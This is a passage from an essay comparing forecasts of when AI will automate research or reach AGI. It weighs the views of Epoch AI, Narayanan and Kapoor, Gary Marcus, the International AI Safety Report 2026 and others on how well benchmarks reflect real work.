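| Extend the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several depend on data from Anthropic. The February date is also sensitive to the size of the speed-up. The 1.7 figure is Anthropic's doubled pace divided by its estimated pace without AI ($2/1.2$). If the total acceleration was only 1.4-fold, as Toby Ord estimates, and AI again caused 80% of the increase, the figure drops to 1.3.

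When a forecasting model assigned a probability under 4% to something that then seems to have happened, either the model or the new measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues were right to shorten their timelines, but METR's wide range and the redacted evidence are reasons not to rely on one point estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Redwood Research's older *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a much lower chance, about 6%, of "powerful AI" by early 2027, though it defined the milestone differently.

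#### Epoch AI

Epoch accepts that models keep beating tests, and its capability index shows that the scores have a lot in common. Epoch is less sure that the tests resemble real work. Its review of the 2025 survey notes that RE-Bench has clean problems with good feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't imply that AI can automate research.

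Epoch mostly publishes trends instead of an official date for AGI. In its review, it largely agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. It hesitates to agree fully mainly because AI revenue has been surprisingly high. Epoch's trends are a good starting point for forecasting next year's test scores, but using them to predict when research will be automated requires a separate estimate of how much the tests differ from actual research.

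#### Narayanan and Kapoor

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that tests don't resemble real work. A lawyer doesn't spend her days answering bar exam questions, so an AI that passes the exam may be of limited use to her. They also separate three steps that forecasts often merge: improving AI models, building useful products from them, and getting organisations to change how they work. Because each step has its own delays, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

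The lack of a large effect on employment or output fits their view, but the speed of revenue growth is harder to reconcile with it. Their argument is also weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own models immediately, so forecasts of rapid automation at Anthropic and slow change in hospitals could both be right.

#### Gary Marcus

Marcus mainly rejects the premise that high scores reflect a real and general ability. He dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). For 2025, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which include following a new film and writing long programs without bugs. This is a better forecast than a general claim that AI lacks understanding, because the tasks are varied and a wrong prediction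 would be easy to spot.

Marcus's record on mathematics is worse. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 the recent breakthroughs, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If those results hold up, familiarity with test questions can't explain them, and Marcus needs to narrow his position to tasks that are harder to check. His doubts about reliability in unfamiliar situations would still stand.

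#### The International AI Safety Report 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report accepts that AI is improving quickly at mathematics, coding and longer tasks, but stresses that its abilities are uneven and that tests before release don't reliably predict its performance in use. It therefore leaves open whether success on tests will carry over to real work. It gives no single date for AGI, and treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as all plausible.

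Malcolm Murray, one of the contributors, told The Guardian in early 2026 that many people had moved their forecast dates later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, HotNews.ro reports. He argued that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. Forecasters moved their dates earlier again within the year, but the inertia he described may still slow the spread of AI through society.
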